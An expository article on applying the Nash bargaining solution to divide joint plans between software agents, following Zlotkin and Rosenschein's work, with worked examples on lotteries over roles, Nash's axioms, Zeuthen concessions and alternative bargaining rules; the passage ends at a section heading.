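# Dividing the work of a joint plan by the Nash bargaining solution, and what misreported utilities do to the division

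## What do agents bargain over when they share a plan?

The Nash bargaining solution is a rule for choosing one agreement among those that two parties might both accept. It selects the one that maximizes the product of their gains. The mathematician John Nash published it in 1950 as part of a general theory of bargaining. From the late 1980s, Gilad Zlotkin and Jeffrey Rosenschein, two computer scientists at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, applied it to computer programs that act on behalf of different owners, which the field calls agents. Two agents can reach their goals with less work by cooperating, but they have to agree on how to divide that work. Applying the rule requires first deciding what counts as an agent's gain, which is less obvious than it looks.

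Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1996), in *Mechanism design for automated negotiation, and its application to task oriented domains*, use a school run to illustrate the problem. One parent has three children at three different schools, and a neighbour has four children to drop off. One child from each family goes to the same school, so either parent could take both in a single trip. The parents could drive those two on alternate days. The neighbour could always take them while the first parent drives all the other children. Or the parents could toss a coin every morning. If they can't agree, each parent drives his or her own children, and neither is worse off than if the other family didn't live nearby.

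Suppose the neighbour's four children also go to four different schools, and each school takes one unit of driving however many children are in the car. The parents drive 3 and 4 units if they work alone, 7 in all. The children attend only six schools between them, so a shared plan takes 6 units. The parents bargain only over who benefits from the one saved trip.

Zlotkin and Rosenschein were interested in bargaining between machines, such as computers at AT&T and MCI that could balance message traffic across both networks but would each try to keep their own company's costs down. Much earlier work on groups of programs assumed that a single designer could order them all to cooperate, but there is no such designer in this setting. Zlotkin and Rosenschein imagine representatives of several companies meeting to compare the proven properties of negotiation procedures, agreeing on one, and then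 building their agents separately. Rosenschein's *Early Research in Multiagent Systems at Hebrew University* traces the work back to a 1985 paper he wrote with Michael Genesereth. The bargaining over tasks starts with *Negotiation and Task Sharing Among Autonomous Agents in Cooperative Domains* (Zlotkin and Rosenschein, 1989), in which two postmen may swap letters before their rounds. *Negotiation and Conflict Resolution in Non-Cooperative Domains* (Zlotkin and Rosenschein, 1990) covers cases where the agents get in each other's way. A book, *Rules of Encounter*, followed in 1994, and three long journal articles in 1996.

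### The quantities

A joint plan is a set of coordinated actions by several agents that reaches a state satisfying their goals. A role is one agent's part of the plan. If the neighbour always covers the shared school, the roles in the school run cost 2 and 4. T is the total cost of the cheapest joint plan, here 6, and M is the cost of its cheapest role, here 2.

An agent's stand-alone cost, c, is what it would spend to reach its goal alone. This is 3 for the first parent and 4 for the neighbour. An agent's worth, w, is the most it is willing to spend to have the goal achieved. If the first parent would drive up to 5 units before keeping the children at home, her worth is 5, though she never has to drive more than her stand-alone cost of 3.

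Either figure can serve as the baseline, b. An agent's utility from a deal is its baseline minus its expected cost under the deal. With stand-alone cost as the baseline, roles costing 2 and 4 give the first parent a utility of 3 − 2 = 1 and the neighbour 4 − 4 = 0. The surplus, S, is the sum of the baselines minus T, which here is 7 − 6 = 1. The parents' utilities add up to S however they divide a plan of cost T.

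The disagreement outcome is what each agent gets if the talks fail. In the school run, each parent then drives alone, spends exactly the baseline, and has a utility of zero. Zlotkin and Rosenschein treat a deal as a candidate only if it gives neither agent a utility below zero and no other deal would be better for one agent without being worse for the other. The deals that meet both conditions form the negotiation set, and the agents bargain over which of them to adopt.

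### Drawing lots for roles

The parents can't split the saved trip on any given morning, because one of them drives to the shared school and the other gets the whole saving.

Zlotkin and Rosenschein's *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains* gives an example in which either of two states of the world would satisfy both agents. Reaching the first takes one role costing 6 and another costing 3. Reaching the second takes two roles costing 5 each. The first plan has the lower total cost, 9 against 10, but it divides the work unequally. Zlotkin and Rosenschein have the agents choose that plan and draw lots for the roles. At even odds, each agent's expected cost is 4.5, which is lower than the certain cost of 5 under the equal plan.

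A joint plan whose roles go to the agents by a lottery with agreed odds is a mixed joint plan. If the first agent takes the role costing 3 with probability p, and the role costing 6 otherwise, then

expected cost to agent 1 = 3p + 6(1 − p)

expected cost to agent 2 = 6p + 3(1 − p)

As p rises from 0 to 1, the first agent's expected cost falls from 6 to 3 and the second's rises from 3 to 6, while the sum stays at 9. The agents can therefore divide the work as finely as they like on average, even though the two roles are indivisible. After the draw, one agent still does twice as much work as the other. An agent that dislikes risk might sensibly prefer a certain cost of 5 to a gamble between 3 and 6, but the theory assumes that agents care only about expected cost.

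The same device works for the parents. Suppose the first parent takes the role costing 2 with probability 3/4 and the role costing 4 with probability 1/4. She expects to drive 2.5 units and the neighbour 3.5, so each saves half a trip. They could also use an all-or-nothing deal, in which one parent visits all six schools and the other stays at home. If the first parent draws the full round with probability 5/12, the expected costs are again 2.5 and 3.5. For the two postmen, Zlotkin and Rosenschein proved that once lotteries are allowed, some all-or-nothing deal always reaches the largest product of utilities. They also noted that splitting the letters gets the job done sooner, so an all-or-nothing deal is less attractive if each postman has to wait at the post office until the last letter is delivered.

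### Two kinds of domain, two baselines

The school run and the postmen's rounds are task-oriented domains. Each agent has a list of separate tasks, and the cost of a set of tasks depends only on which tasks are in it. One agent's work doesn't help or hinder the other's unless they have arranged it. Each agent can therefore always do its own list at its stand-alone cost, so an acceptable deal always exists, even if it is only the one in which every agent keeps its own tasks.

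In a state-oriented domain the goal is a condition of the world, and actions have side effects. Zlotkin and Rosenschein give the example of a couple with one car. On a weekday both need to get to work, and the best plan for either alone is to take the car, which strands the other. If he drives her to her job and then goes on to his, both arrive, but he drives further than he would alone. At the weekend she takes the car to a baseball game, which unintentionally helps him by clearing the garage, where he wants to do carpentry.

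Ordinary side effects break the stand-alone baseline. For example, three agents might want to use a resource that has room for two at a time. Two of them need it for two units of time, and the third needs it for three. Using it is free, and waiting costs 1 per unit of time. Each agent would have a cost of zero if it were alone, but with all three present, one has to wait two units. Measured from the baseline of zero, that agent's utility is −2. No agent agrees to wait, so the negotiation fails and, as Zlotkin and Rosenschein point out, none of them gets the resource.

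That is a silly result if the agent in question would have been quite happy to wait. The fault lies in the comparison. Stand-alone cost is what an agent would spend in a world without the others, and no outcome of the talks brings that world back. In a task-oriented domain the discrepancy never shows, because an agent whose talks fail really does go off and finish its tasks at cost c. In a state-oriented domain Zlotkin and Rosenschein assume that failed talks leave the world in its initial state, with no work done and ordinarily no goal achieved. The live choice is between the deal and nothing, and the natural measure of a deal is then worth minus cost. Disagreement still has a utility of zero on this scale, since the agent gets nothing and spends nothing. (The exception is an agent whose goal already holds at the start. It keeps its goal for free if the talks fail, and it has every reason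 to make them fail if the deal on offer would undo it.)

The assumption that both agents get zero utility if talks fail is a strong one. When a couple can't agree about the car, one of them usually takes it anyway. If an agent can achieve its goal alone after talks fail, its disagreement utility is w − c, not zero, and any division computed from zero is wrong for that case.

Worth has other drawbacks as a baseline. An opponent who knows an agent's goal and the layout of the world can work out the agent's stand-alone cost, but worth is a private attitude, and an agent can understate it to get less work. Some agents also have no limit to state, because they would do any amount of work to reach their goal. For two agents of that kind, Zlotkin and Rosenschein use another baseline, which they describe as tidiness. Each agent offers to do enough of the joint plan that the other's share is less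 than the other's stand-alone cost.

### When a deal exists

Most of the worked examples use a toy world of blocks in numbered slots on a table. Picking up a block costs 1, putting it down costs 1, and an agent can hold only one block at a time.

In the easiest case, a white block stands in slot 1 and a black block in slot 2. One agent wants the white block alone in slot 2, and the other wants the black block alone in slot 1. Either agent by itself would need four operations, two to clear the obstructing block and two to move its own. Together they can lift both blocks at once and swap their places, with two operations each.

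In a variation, the first agent wants the white block in slot 2 but not directly on the table, and the second wants the black block in slot 1, also off the table. Alone, each would put its own block on top of the other's, at a cost of 2. They can't both do that, so to satisfy both goals they must fetch two grey blocks from slot 3 to serve as bases. Four blocks then have to move once each, which takes eight operations. One agent holds a block in the air (a role costing 2) while the other rearranges the remaining three (a role costing 6). If each agent will do no more work than its stand-alone cost of 2, they can't complete the plan, which costs 8. If the agents' worths are instead 3 and 6, they will do up to 9 units of work between them, and a deal is possible.

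Zlotkin and Rosenschein prove that two conditions decide the matter:

- the sum condition: b₁ + b₂ ≥ T
- the minimum condition: the smaller of b₁ and b₂ is at least M

Both conditions are necessary. In an acceptable deal, each agent's expected cost is no more than its baseline. The two expected costs add up to T, so the baselines must sum to at least T, which is the sum condition. Each expected cost is also a weighted average of the costs of the two roles, so no choice of odds can bring it below the cost of the cheaper role. Each baseline must therefore be at least that cost, which is the minimum condition. A large surplus isn't enough to meet it. Worths of 1 and 9 sum to 10, which is more than 8, but the first agent would have to spend at least 2, more than its worth, even if it were certain to get the light role.

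The two conditions are also sufficient for an acceptable deal to exist. Let agent 1 have the smaller baseline, and first consider giving it the lower-cost role. If agent 2's baseline is at least T − M, the cost of the other role, both agents accept. If not, agent 1 can take the heavier role just often enough to raise its expected cost to exactly b₁. Agent 2's expected cost is then T − b₁, which is at most b₂ by the sum condition. This second deal gives agent 2 the entire surplus, so it serves to prove that an acceptable deal exists, not to recommend a division.

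| Encounter | Baselines | Roles | T | S | Acceptable deal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School run | 3 and 4 (stand-alone) | 2 and 4 | 6 | 1 | Yes |
| Exchanging two blocks | 4 and 4 (stand-alone) | 2 and 2 | 4 | 4 | Yes |
| Blocks needing bases | 2 and 2 (stand-alone) | 2 and 6 | 8 | −4 | No: the sum is too small |
| Blocks needing bases | 3 and 6 (worth) | 2 and 6 | 8 | 1 | Yes |
| Blocks needing bases | 1 and 9 (worth) | 2 and 6 | 8 | 2 | No: 1 is less than M |

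The theorem requires only that some joint plan meet both conditions, not necessarily the plan with the least total work. Agents with baselines of 2 and 10 could not use a plan with roles of 3 and 6, but they could use a plan with more total work and roles of 1 and 9, if one existed.

An acceptable deal can still leave an agent worse off than it would have been alone. With worths of 3 and 6, the lottery that splits the surplus evenly gives the first agent the light role with probability 7/8. The first agent then expects to spend 2.5 and the second 5.5, so each has a utility of ½. Alone, each would have spent 2, for utilities of 1 and 4. Zlotkin and Rosenschein call a situation a compromise when an agent would rather be alone but still prefers some deal to nothing, and cooperative when the agent welcomes the other's presence. The same encounter can be cooperative for one agent and a compromise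 for the other. If one agent wants white on top of black in slot 2 and the other wants black on top of white in slot 1, no state satisfies both, so the agents have no work to share and can only toss a coin over whose goal to pursue.

### What the model assumes

The lottery depends on several simplifying assumptions that Zlotkin and Rosenschein state explicitly. Agents maximise expected utility, so they prefer a 51% chance of $100 to a certain $50. All agents have the same abilities, and an operation costs the same whoever performs it. If costs differed between agents, swapping roles would change the total cost of the plan, and expected costs would no longer add up to a fixed T. The designers can also convert their agents' utilities into common units.

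Each negotiation is separate, so agents cannot make promises about future encounters or expect their reputations to carry over. They therefore cannot take turns on even and odd days, as most parents probably would. Instead, they toss a coin, which evens out their expected work in a single encounter rather than their actual work over a month.

The theory assumes that commitments are binding. A lottery would be useless otherwise, because an agent that draws the role costing 6 may well wish it had never agreed. Someone must therefore be able to monitor the promise and enforce it if necessary. The 1989 paper also assumes complete knowledge, meaning that each agent knows the other's tasks and costs. Zlotkin and Rosenschein drop that assumption later in the paper to study lying.

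The agents can't make side payments, so an agent with a heavy role can't ask for money in return. An agent can transfer utility to the other only by doing more of the work, so the two bargain over the probability that each plays each role.

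## Why maximise the product of utilities?

The negotiation set usually contains more than one deal. The sum of the agents' utilities can't be used to choose between deals that divide the same plan differently, because they all have the same total, S. The product of the utilities does vary between these deals. It is close to zero when either agent gets almost nothing, and it peaks between those two extremes.

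Other formulas, such as the sum of the square roots, behave like that too. Nash's case for the product is that no other rule meets a short list of conditions. In an older argument, two negotiators make concessions until they reach the deal that maximises the product.

### Nash's conditions

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considered cases such as a single seller facing a single buyer, or an employer facing a union. He assumed that both sides are highly rational and equally skilled, and that each knows the other's preferences. He measured those preferences by choices between lotteries, which leaves the zero and the unit of each person's utility open. He set the zero at the disagreement outcome but left the unit arbitrary, so in his theory it is meaningless to say that one side gained twice as much as the other.

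Applied to shared work, his conditions are these:

- **Efficiency.** The agents don't adopt a deal if some other deal would leave both of them with less work.
- **Symmetry.** If the set of possible utilities looks the same with the agents' names swapped, the agents get equal utilities.
- **Scale invariance.** Measuring one agent's work in minutes and the other's in hours makes no difference to the deal, so an agent gains nothing by a mere change of units.
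- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** If some deals that the agents would have passed over become impossible, the agents still choose the deal they would have chosen before.

The last one is the least obvious, and Nash gave a separate argument for it. Suppose two rational people would settle on a certain bargain out of a large set. They should then be willing to promise each other not to pursue some of the others, since they weren't going to adopt them anyway. They would still settle on the same bargain after the promise had made the set smaller.

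Nash's worked example is a barter between Bill, who owns a book, whip, ball, bat and box, and Jack, who owns a pen, toy, knife and hat. He assigns each object a value to each man. If they trade only whole objects, the negotiation set contains seven pairs of gains, with Bill's first: (18, 0), (16, 2), (14, 4), (12, 5), (8, 6), (6, 7) and (2, 8). The products are 0, 32, 56, 60, 48, 42 and 16, so the rule selects (12, 5). Bill trades the book, whip, ball and bat for the pen, toy and knife. The ball is worth 2 to Bill and only 1 to Jack, so giving Jack the ball lowers the total gain from 18 to 17, but it raises the product from 56 to 60.

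### The proof

Nash's proof takes five steps, which the barter makes easier to follow.

1. Set each agent's utility from disagreement to zero. Measuring utility from a baseline has already done this wherever failed talks leave both agents with nothing.

2. Find the deal with the largest product and divide each agent's utilities by what that agent gets from it. The deal then sits at (1, 1). Every product has shrunk by the same factor, so (1, 1) still has the largest. For the barter, divide Bill's gains by 12 and Jack's by 5.

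3. Draw the line u₁ + u₂ = 2, which passes through (1, 1). No possible deal lies above it. Suppose one did, at (a, b) with a + b > 2. The agents could then hold a lottery that gives (a, b) with a small probability ε and (1, 1) otherwise. The product of their expected utilities would be

   [1 + ε(a − 1)] × [1 + ε(b − 1)] = 1 + ε(a + b − 2) + ε²(a − 1)(b − 1)

For small enough ε the middle term outweighs the last, and the product exceeds 1, which contradicts the choice of (1, 1). In the barter, the neighbouring deal (14, 4) becomes (1.17, 0.8), which sums to 1.97, and (6, 7) becomes (0.5, 1.4), which sums to 1.9.

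4. Draw a square with one side on that line, placed symmetrically about the diagonal u₁ = u₂ and big enough to enclose every possible deal. Pretend for a moment that every point of the square is available. By symmetry the agents get equal utilities, and by efficiency they choose a point on the outer side. Only (1, 1) satisfies both.

5. Take the imaginary deals away again. The real deals all lie inside the square and (1, 1) is one of them, so by independence the agents still choose it. Undoing the change of units gives the product-maximising deal of the original problem.

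Nash's proof requires the set of possible utilities to be convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. He makes the set convex by allowing lotteries, in which the bargainers toss a suitably weighted coin to choose between any two deals. Convexity also ensures that only one point has the largest product.

None of the four conditions is redundant. *Nonconvex Bargaining Problems* (Xu and Yoshihara, 2004) shows this for slightly generalised versions of the conditions by giving, for each one, a rule that breaks it but satisfies the other three. Maximising the sum of utilities breaks only scale invariance. Maximising u₁²u₂, which favours agent 1, breaks only symmetry. A rule that accepts every efficient deal breaks only independence.

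### Concessions that end at the same deal

Nash's proof does not describe how negotiators make offers. The economist Frederik Zeuthen had described such a process in 1930, twenty years earlier. In his theory, each negotiator makes a proposal, and the one less willing to risk a breakdown gives way. John Harsanyi compared the two theories in *Approaches to the Bargaining Problem Before and After the Theory of Games* (1956). *A Zeuthen-Hicks Theory of Bargaining* (Bishop, 1964) credits Harsanyi with restating Zeuthen's theory in modern utility terms and showing that it leads to Nash's settlement.

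Let x₁ be agent 1's current offer and x₂ agent 2's. Agent 1 can accept x₂ and get u₁(x₂) for certain. Or it can hold out for x₁, which it gets only if agent 2 gives in. If agent 2 stands firm with probability p, holding out is worth (1 − p)u₁(x₁). Agent 1 is therefore willing to hold out as long as p is no larger than

Z₁ = [u₁(x₁) − u₁(x₂)] / u₁(x₁)

This is Zeuthen's measure of risk. The numerator is what agent 1 loses by accepting the other's offer, and the denominator is what it loses if the talks collapse. If agent 2 offers it almost nothing, agent 1's value is near 1 and it has little to lose by refusing to concede. Agent 2's value, Z₂, has the same form with the roles reversed.

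Zeuthen's rule is that the agent with the lower value concedes. Suppose that is agent 1. Then, as Endriss (2006) notes in *Monotonic Concession Protocols for Multilateral Negotiation*, a little algebra brings out the product:

Z₁ ≤ Z₂

1 − u₁(x₂)/u₁(x₁) ≤ 1 − u₂(x₁)/u₂(x₂)

u₁(x₂)/u₁(x₁) ≥ u₂(x₁)/u₂(x₂)

u₁(x₂) × u₂(x₂) ≥ u₁(x₁) × u₂(x₁)

The left side of the last line is the product of both agents' utilities under agent 2's offer, and the right side is the product under agent 1's. So the agent whose offer has the lower product always concedes, even if neither agent has considered the products.

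Zlotkin and Rosenschein turned this into a procedure for machines, the monotonic concession protocol. In each round, both agents make an offer at the same time. An agent may only repeat its last offer or make one that is better for the other side. The talks succeed when one agent offers the other at least as much as the other is asking for. They fail if neither agent concedes in a round. If the number of possible deals is finite, the talks must end.

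The protocol sets the rules, but an agent also needs a strategy. In the strategy based on Zeuthen, an agent first proposes the deal that is best for itself. Whenever its risk value is lower than or equal to the other agent's, it makes the smallest concession that will make the other agent concede next. If Bill and Jack bargained this way over their seven deals, the talks would run as follows.

| Round | Bill's offer | Jack's offer | Bill's risk value | Jack's risk value | Next to concede |
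|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (18, 0) | (2, 8) | 0.89 | 1.00 | Bill |
| 2 | (16, 2) | (2, 8) | 0.88 | 0.75 | Jack |
| 3 | (16, 2) | (6, 7) | 0.63 | 0.71 | Bill |
| 4 | (14, 4) | (6, 7) | 0.57 | 0.43 | Jack |
| 5 | (14, 4) | (12, 5) | 0.14 | 0.20 | Bill |
| 6 | (12, 5) | (12, 5) | | | Agreement |

After round 4, Jack skips the deal (8, 6) because its product, 48, is lower than the 56 of Bill's standing offer, and Jack would have had to concede again. Each concession is to an offer with a higher product than the other agent's standing offer, until one agent proposes the deal with the highest product and never has to concede again.

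The weak point of the argument is the step from the risk values to the concession. Agent 1 can use expected utility to calculate how much risk it can tolerate, but not how likely agent 2 is to stand firm. Endriss explains that Harsanyi needed two further postulates, symmetry and monotonicity, to conclude that the agent with the lower tolerance concedes. Endriss also points out that Harsanyi ignored the possibility that both agents accept each other's offers at once. Allowing for this changes agent 1's threshold to [u₁(x₁) − u₁(x₂)] / [u₁(x₁) + u₁(x₂)], but the agents still rank in the same order, so the same one concedes.

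Zeuthen's strategy has a practical problem in the last round. Zlotkin and Rosenschein describe two agents that each have one letter for the same address. Only two deals are worth considering, and in each, one agent delivers both letters. The risk values are equal, so both agents concede, and a coin toss decides who delivers the letters. But an agent that expects its opponent to follow the strategy and concede does better to stand firm and let the opponent deliver both, so the strategy is not in equilibrium. Zlotkin and Rosenschein repair it by having the agents randomise in the last round between conceding and standing firm. That is an equilibrium, but sometimes both agents stand firm and lose the deal. If the agents can offer lotteries in every round, and not just toss a coin at the end, the original strategy is in equilibrium.

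Designers who only want agents to reach a product-maximising deal can achieve this in one round. Zlotkin and Rosenschein describe a one-step protocol in which each agent submits one proposal and the rules adopt the one with the higher product of utilities. An agent can do no better than to propose its favourite among the product-maximising deals. The protocol is stable, efficient and quick, but it does not justify using the product, because the designers wrote that criterion into the rules.

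### Taking turns

Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model replaces the risk of breakdown with the loss from delay. The agents take turns making offers, and the agent who receives an offer either accepts it or rejects it and makes the next one. Each round multiplies both agents' utilities by a factor δ slightly below 1. In equilibrium, each agent offers the other exactly what the other could get by waiting a round and making its own offer. If agent 1 would offer x and agent 2 would offer y, then u₂(x) = δu₂(y) and u₁(y) = δu₁(x). Multiplying the first equation by u₁(x) and substituting the second shows that x and y have the same product of utilities. They lie on either side of the product-maximising deal and converge on it as δ approaches 1. If the agents can divide a surplus of 12 as they like, the agent that goes first gets 6.32 when δ is 0.9 and 6.03 when δ is 0.99. A more patient agent gets a larger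 share, so the model supports the plain product only for equally patient agents.

Nakayama's *The Nash Bargaining Solution as Mutual Expected-Utility Maximization* (1988) lists some of the other derivations and adds one in which each agent makes a single decision based on its beliefs about the other. *Bargaining via Weber's law* (2024) starts from the psychological law that people notice a change only if it is large enough in proportion to what they already have. Two bargainers who are equally sensitive to such changes also reach the largest product of utilities.

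Most of these derivations rely on proportional changes in utility, so they are not fully independent support for maximising the product. At the largest product, raising one agent's utility by a further 1% would lower the other's by at least about 1%. Zeuthen's risk value is a ratio of utilities, Rubinstein's delay removes a fixed fraction of them, and Weber's law is about proportional change. The derivations give much less reason to maximise the product when bargainers think in absolute hours of work.

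### Are the unchosen deals really irrelevant?

Most criticism of Nash's theory concerns independence of irrelevant alternatives. A joint plan can show why. Suppose agent 1's baseline is 18, agent 2's is 12, and the most efficient joint plan takes 18 units of work, leaving a surplus of 12. Suppose first that a single agent could carry out the whole plan. All-or-nothing lotteries can then produce any division of the surplus, and the product of utilities is largest at (6, 6).

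Now suppose the plan needs both agents, with one role taking 6 units of work and the other 12. Agent 2 must do at least 6 units, so its utility can't go above 6. Agent 1 can still get anything from 6 to 12. The deal (6, 6) remains available, so by independence the agents still choose it. Agent 2 therefore takes the light role every time, which is the best available division for agent 2 and the worst for agent 1.

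Agent 1 has some grounds for complaint here. When all the deals were available, each agent gave up half of the most it could have got, but now agent 2 gives up nothing. On this view, the lost deals mattered even though nobody would have chosen them, because they showed how much agent 2 was conceding.

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proved that a different set of four axioms also leads to a unique rule. Their rule gives both agents the same fraction of the most each could get from any acceptable deal, and makes that fraction as large as possible. In the example, the maxima are 12 and 6, so the agents get 8 and 4, and agent 1 draws the light role a third of the time.

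Kalai and Smorodinsky replace independence with a monotonicity condition. Roughly, if new deals improve what agent 2 can get at given levels of agent 1's utility, and neither agent's maximum utility changes, agent 2 shouldn't end up worse off. The product rule can violate this. Suppose the agents discover another plan, with roles they can't swap, that gives agent 1 a utility of 12 and agent 2 a utility of 3. Previously agent 2 got nothing whenever agent 1 got 12. If the agents can also hold lotteries between this plan and the old deals, the deal with the largest product moves from (6, 6) to (9, 4.5), so agent 2 ends up worse off. Under Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule, the deal moves from (8, 4) to (9, 4.5), and both agents gain.

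A third rule, which economists call egalitarian, gives the agents the highest equal utilities they can reach. It satisfies independence but not scale invariance, since equal utilities are meaningful only if the agents measure utility in common units. It can also waste effort. If the roles in the example require 7 and 11 units of work, agent 2 can get at most 5, while agent 1 gets at least 7. Their utilities can be equalised only by giving agent 1 two units of pointless work. The product rule gives (7, 5) instead.

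Someone who rejects independence can still accept the product rule. Rachmilevitch (2012), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, cites a result by Geoffroy de Clippel that doesn't assume independence and uses two other conditions. The first is that each agent gets at least as much as it would expect from a coin toss that lets the winner choose the deal. The second is that the agreement stays the same if the disagreement outcome moves part of the way towards it. For two agents, only the product rule meets both conditions. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule meets only the first.

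Rachmilevitch gives another reason to favour the product. Suppose the agents do have common units, but can't agree whether to maximise the sum of their utilities or to equalise them. They might at least insist that each agent gets no less than the smaller of the two utilities those principles would give them. Among continuous, scale-invariant rules for two agents, only maximising the product always satisfies this, at least when ties for the largest sum are broken suitably. With three or more agents, no scale-invariant rule does.

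The dispute is over which deals influence a bargain. In Zeuthen's account, agents look only at the two current offers, so deals that neither has proposed have no influence. If agents instead measure their concessions against the best they could have got, those deals do matter, and Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule is more natural.

### Where the three rules agree

In many work-sharing problems, the product, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules pick equivalent deals. Zhang (2009), in *Axiomatic Characterization of Task Oriented Negotiation*, proves that they always do so in task-oriented domains with lotteries. He assumes, as Zlotkin and Rosenschein do for most of their results, that doing two lists of tasks together never takes more work than doing them separately.

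In his example, agent 1 has to do tasks a and b, which costs 2, and agent 2 has to do b and c, which costs 4. Doing all three tasks costs 5, so the surplus is 1. Under each of the rules, the agents can hold an all-or-nothing lottery in which agent 1 does everything with probability 0.3. Agent 1's expected cost is then 1.5 and agent 2's is 3.5, so each saves 0.5.

Zhang's explanation is that both agents have the same cost function, so neither can gain bargaining power from having a different utility. The geometry gives a more exact reason. Adding tasks to a list never lowers its cost, so the combined list costs at least as much as either agent's own (T ≥ c₁ and T ≥ c₂). The surplus, S = c₁ + c₂ − T, is therefore no larger than either stand-alone cost. Either agent could then receive the whole surplus without doing a negative amount of work, and an all-or-nothing lottery can arrange it. The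 efficient deals therefore form a complete straight line from (S, 0) to (0, S). Both agents have the same maximum, so equal fractions of the maximum are equal utilities, and the midpoint of the line, where the utilities are equal, also has the largest product.

Zhang can therefore replace Nash's conditions with ones that refer directly to work. Besides efficiency and the requirement that nobody loses, the main condition is workload balance, which keeps the difference between the agents' workloads as close as possible to what it was before they cooperated. In the example, agent 2 had 2 more units of work than agent 1 before cooperating, and it still does. Zhang's conditions don't include independence of irrelevant alternatives.

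The result doesn't extend to every joint plan. In the earlier example, with roles costing 6 and 12, each agent had to do some work, which removed part of the line. A worth greater than T has a similar effect, because an agent can't save more than T even if the other does everything. So in a state-oriented domain, the designers have to choose between the rules.

### What Zlotkin and Rosenschein take from Nash

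Zlotkin and Rosenschein assume efficiency, symmetry, a version of scale invariance and that neither agent does worse than under disagreement. They don't assume independence of irrelevant alternatives, though they remark that it holds in some cases. They also don't assume that the set of deals is convex or continuous. Without those assumptions they can't use Nash's theorem to show that the product is the only acceptable rule, and they don't try to. They call Nash's solution "a reasonable bargaining outcome, when it is applicable" and treat it as a rule designers might agree on in advance.

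The goal is a product-maximising mechanism, a procedure that treats the agents alike and whose equilibrium strategy leads to a deal with the largest product of their utilities. If several deals tie, the procedure takes the one with the largest sum of utilities, and if those sums also tie, it chooses at random.

Those tie-breaking rules matter when the agents can't use lotteries. In Zhang's example, if each task must go to a particular agent for certain, one agent or the other gets the entire surplus of 1. The utilities are then (1, 0) or (0, 1), and both products are zero. Zhang's list of product-maximising deals also includes one that saves neither agent anything, since its product is zero too. Comparing the sums of utilities rules out that deal but doesn't separate the other two. Workload balance doesn't separate them either, because both leave the difference between the agents' workloads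 equally far from the original difference, so the choice has to be made by chance.

A mixed joint plan is also more limited than Nash's lottery. Nash's bargainers can randomise between any two deals, but Zlotkin and Rosenschein's agents can only draw lots for the roles within a single plan. As Zhang points out, the resulting set of utilities need not be convex. This causes no problem in a task-oriented domain, because every efficient deal has an equivalent on the straight line of all-or-nothing deals.

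The third step of Nash's proof fails if the agents can't use lotteries to mix deals. In the previous section's example, they choose between a plan with roles of 3 and 6 and one with two roles of 5. If each agent has a baseline of 7, the first plan yields utilities of (4, 1) or (1, 4), depending on who gets which role, and the second yields (2, 2). All three products are 4. Halving every utility moves the equal plan to (1, 1) and the unequal plan to (2, ½) or (½, 2), which are both above the line that was supposed to enclose every deal.

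Without lotteries, small changes in the baseline can change which plan the agents carry out. With baselines of 8, the unequal plan has the larger product, 10 against 9. With baselines of 6.5, the equal plan has the larger product, 2.25 against 1.75, so the agents do 10 units of work in total, although the unequal plan takes only 9. With lotteries, they would choose the unequal plan at both baselines.

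Part of Nash's theorem holds without convexity. Xu and Yoshihara consider sets of utilities that need not be convex, but in which an agent can always throw utility away. For these sets, efficiency, symmetry, scale invariance and independence still imply maximising the product, provided that the rule may select several deals. Symmetry then has to be weaker, because when the agents are in identical positions, the rule may select (4, 1) as long as it also selects (1, 4). It no longer guarantees that the agents get the same utility.

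## How does the product fix each agent's share of the work?

For two agents with equal abilities, the rule reduces to a short formula. Suppose they have a joint plan with total cost T, and they can use lotteries to divide the work as finely as they like. Their utilities then add up to S = b₁ + b₂ − T under every division. If agent 1 gets u₁, agent 2 gets S − u₁, and the product is

u₁(S − u₁) = (S/2)² − (u₁ − S/2)²

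The last term can only lower the product, so the product is largest when u₁ = S/2. Each agent gets half the surplus. An agent's expected work is its baseline minus its utility, which gives

expected work of agent 1 = b₁ − S/2 = (T + b₁ − b₂)/2

expected work of agent 2 = b₂ − S/2 = (T + b₂ − b₁)/2

So the agent with the higher baseline does half the total work plus half the difference between the baselines, and the other agent does the rest. For the school run, this again gives 2.5 and 3.5 units of driving.

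The baselines affect the division only through the difference between them. If both rise by 10, both agents' calculated utilities rise, but each agent does the same work as before. If only agent 1's baseline rises by 1, agent 1 does half a unit more work and agent 2 does half a unit less.

### From shares to odds

The agents still have to turn these expected shares into a lottery. The plan has a light role costing M and a heavy role costing T − M. If agent 1 takes the light role with probability p, its expected work is pM + (1 − p)(T − M). Setting this equal to (T + b₁ − b₂)/2 and solving for p gives

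p = ½ + (b₂ − b₁) / [2(T − 2M)]

T − 2M is the difference in work between the two roles. If the agents' baselines are equal, they toss a fair coin for the roles. Otherwise, the agent with the lower baseline gets a better chance of the lighter role. The smaller the difference between the roles, the further the odds must move from even to change expected work by the same amount.

The formulas reproduce the lottery that Zlotkin and Rosenschein give for the blocks example with roles costing 2 and 6 and worths of 3 and 6. Agent 1's expected work is (8 + 3 − 6)/2 = 2.5, and its chance of the light role is ½ + 3/8 = 7/8. The other acceptable lotteries all have smaller products:

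| Agent 1's chance of the light role | Expected work | Utilities | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3/4 | 3 and 5 | 0 and 1 | 0 |
| 13/16 | 2.75 and 5.25 | 0.25 and 0.75 | 0.1875 |
| 7/8 | 2.5 and 5.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 15/16 | 2.25 and 5.75 | 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.1875 |
| 1 | 2 and 6 | 1 and 0 | 0 |

The two agents are in the same position apart from how much they care. Agent 2 nevertheless does more than twice as much work, because it is willing to. Zlotkin and Rosenschein remark on this themselves: the more an agent is willing to pay, the more it has to pay. (That gives it a reason to feign indifference.)

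The rule can divide the work unequally even when both agents would accept equal shares. With the worths above, agent 1 would refuse an equal share of 4, so agent 2 has to do more if they are to agree. But if the worths are 10 and 13, both agents would accept 4 units each, for utilities of 6 and 9 and a product of 54. The rule still assigns 2.5 units to agent 1 and 5.5 to agent 2, because this gives each a utility of 7.5 and raises the product to 56.25. It equalises the gains, not the work. Whether that is fair depends on whether caring more about a goal is a good reason to do more of the work, which can't be settled mathematically.

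### When the formula asks for less than the cheapest role

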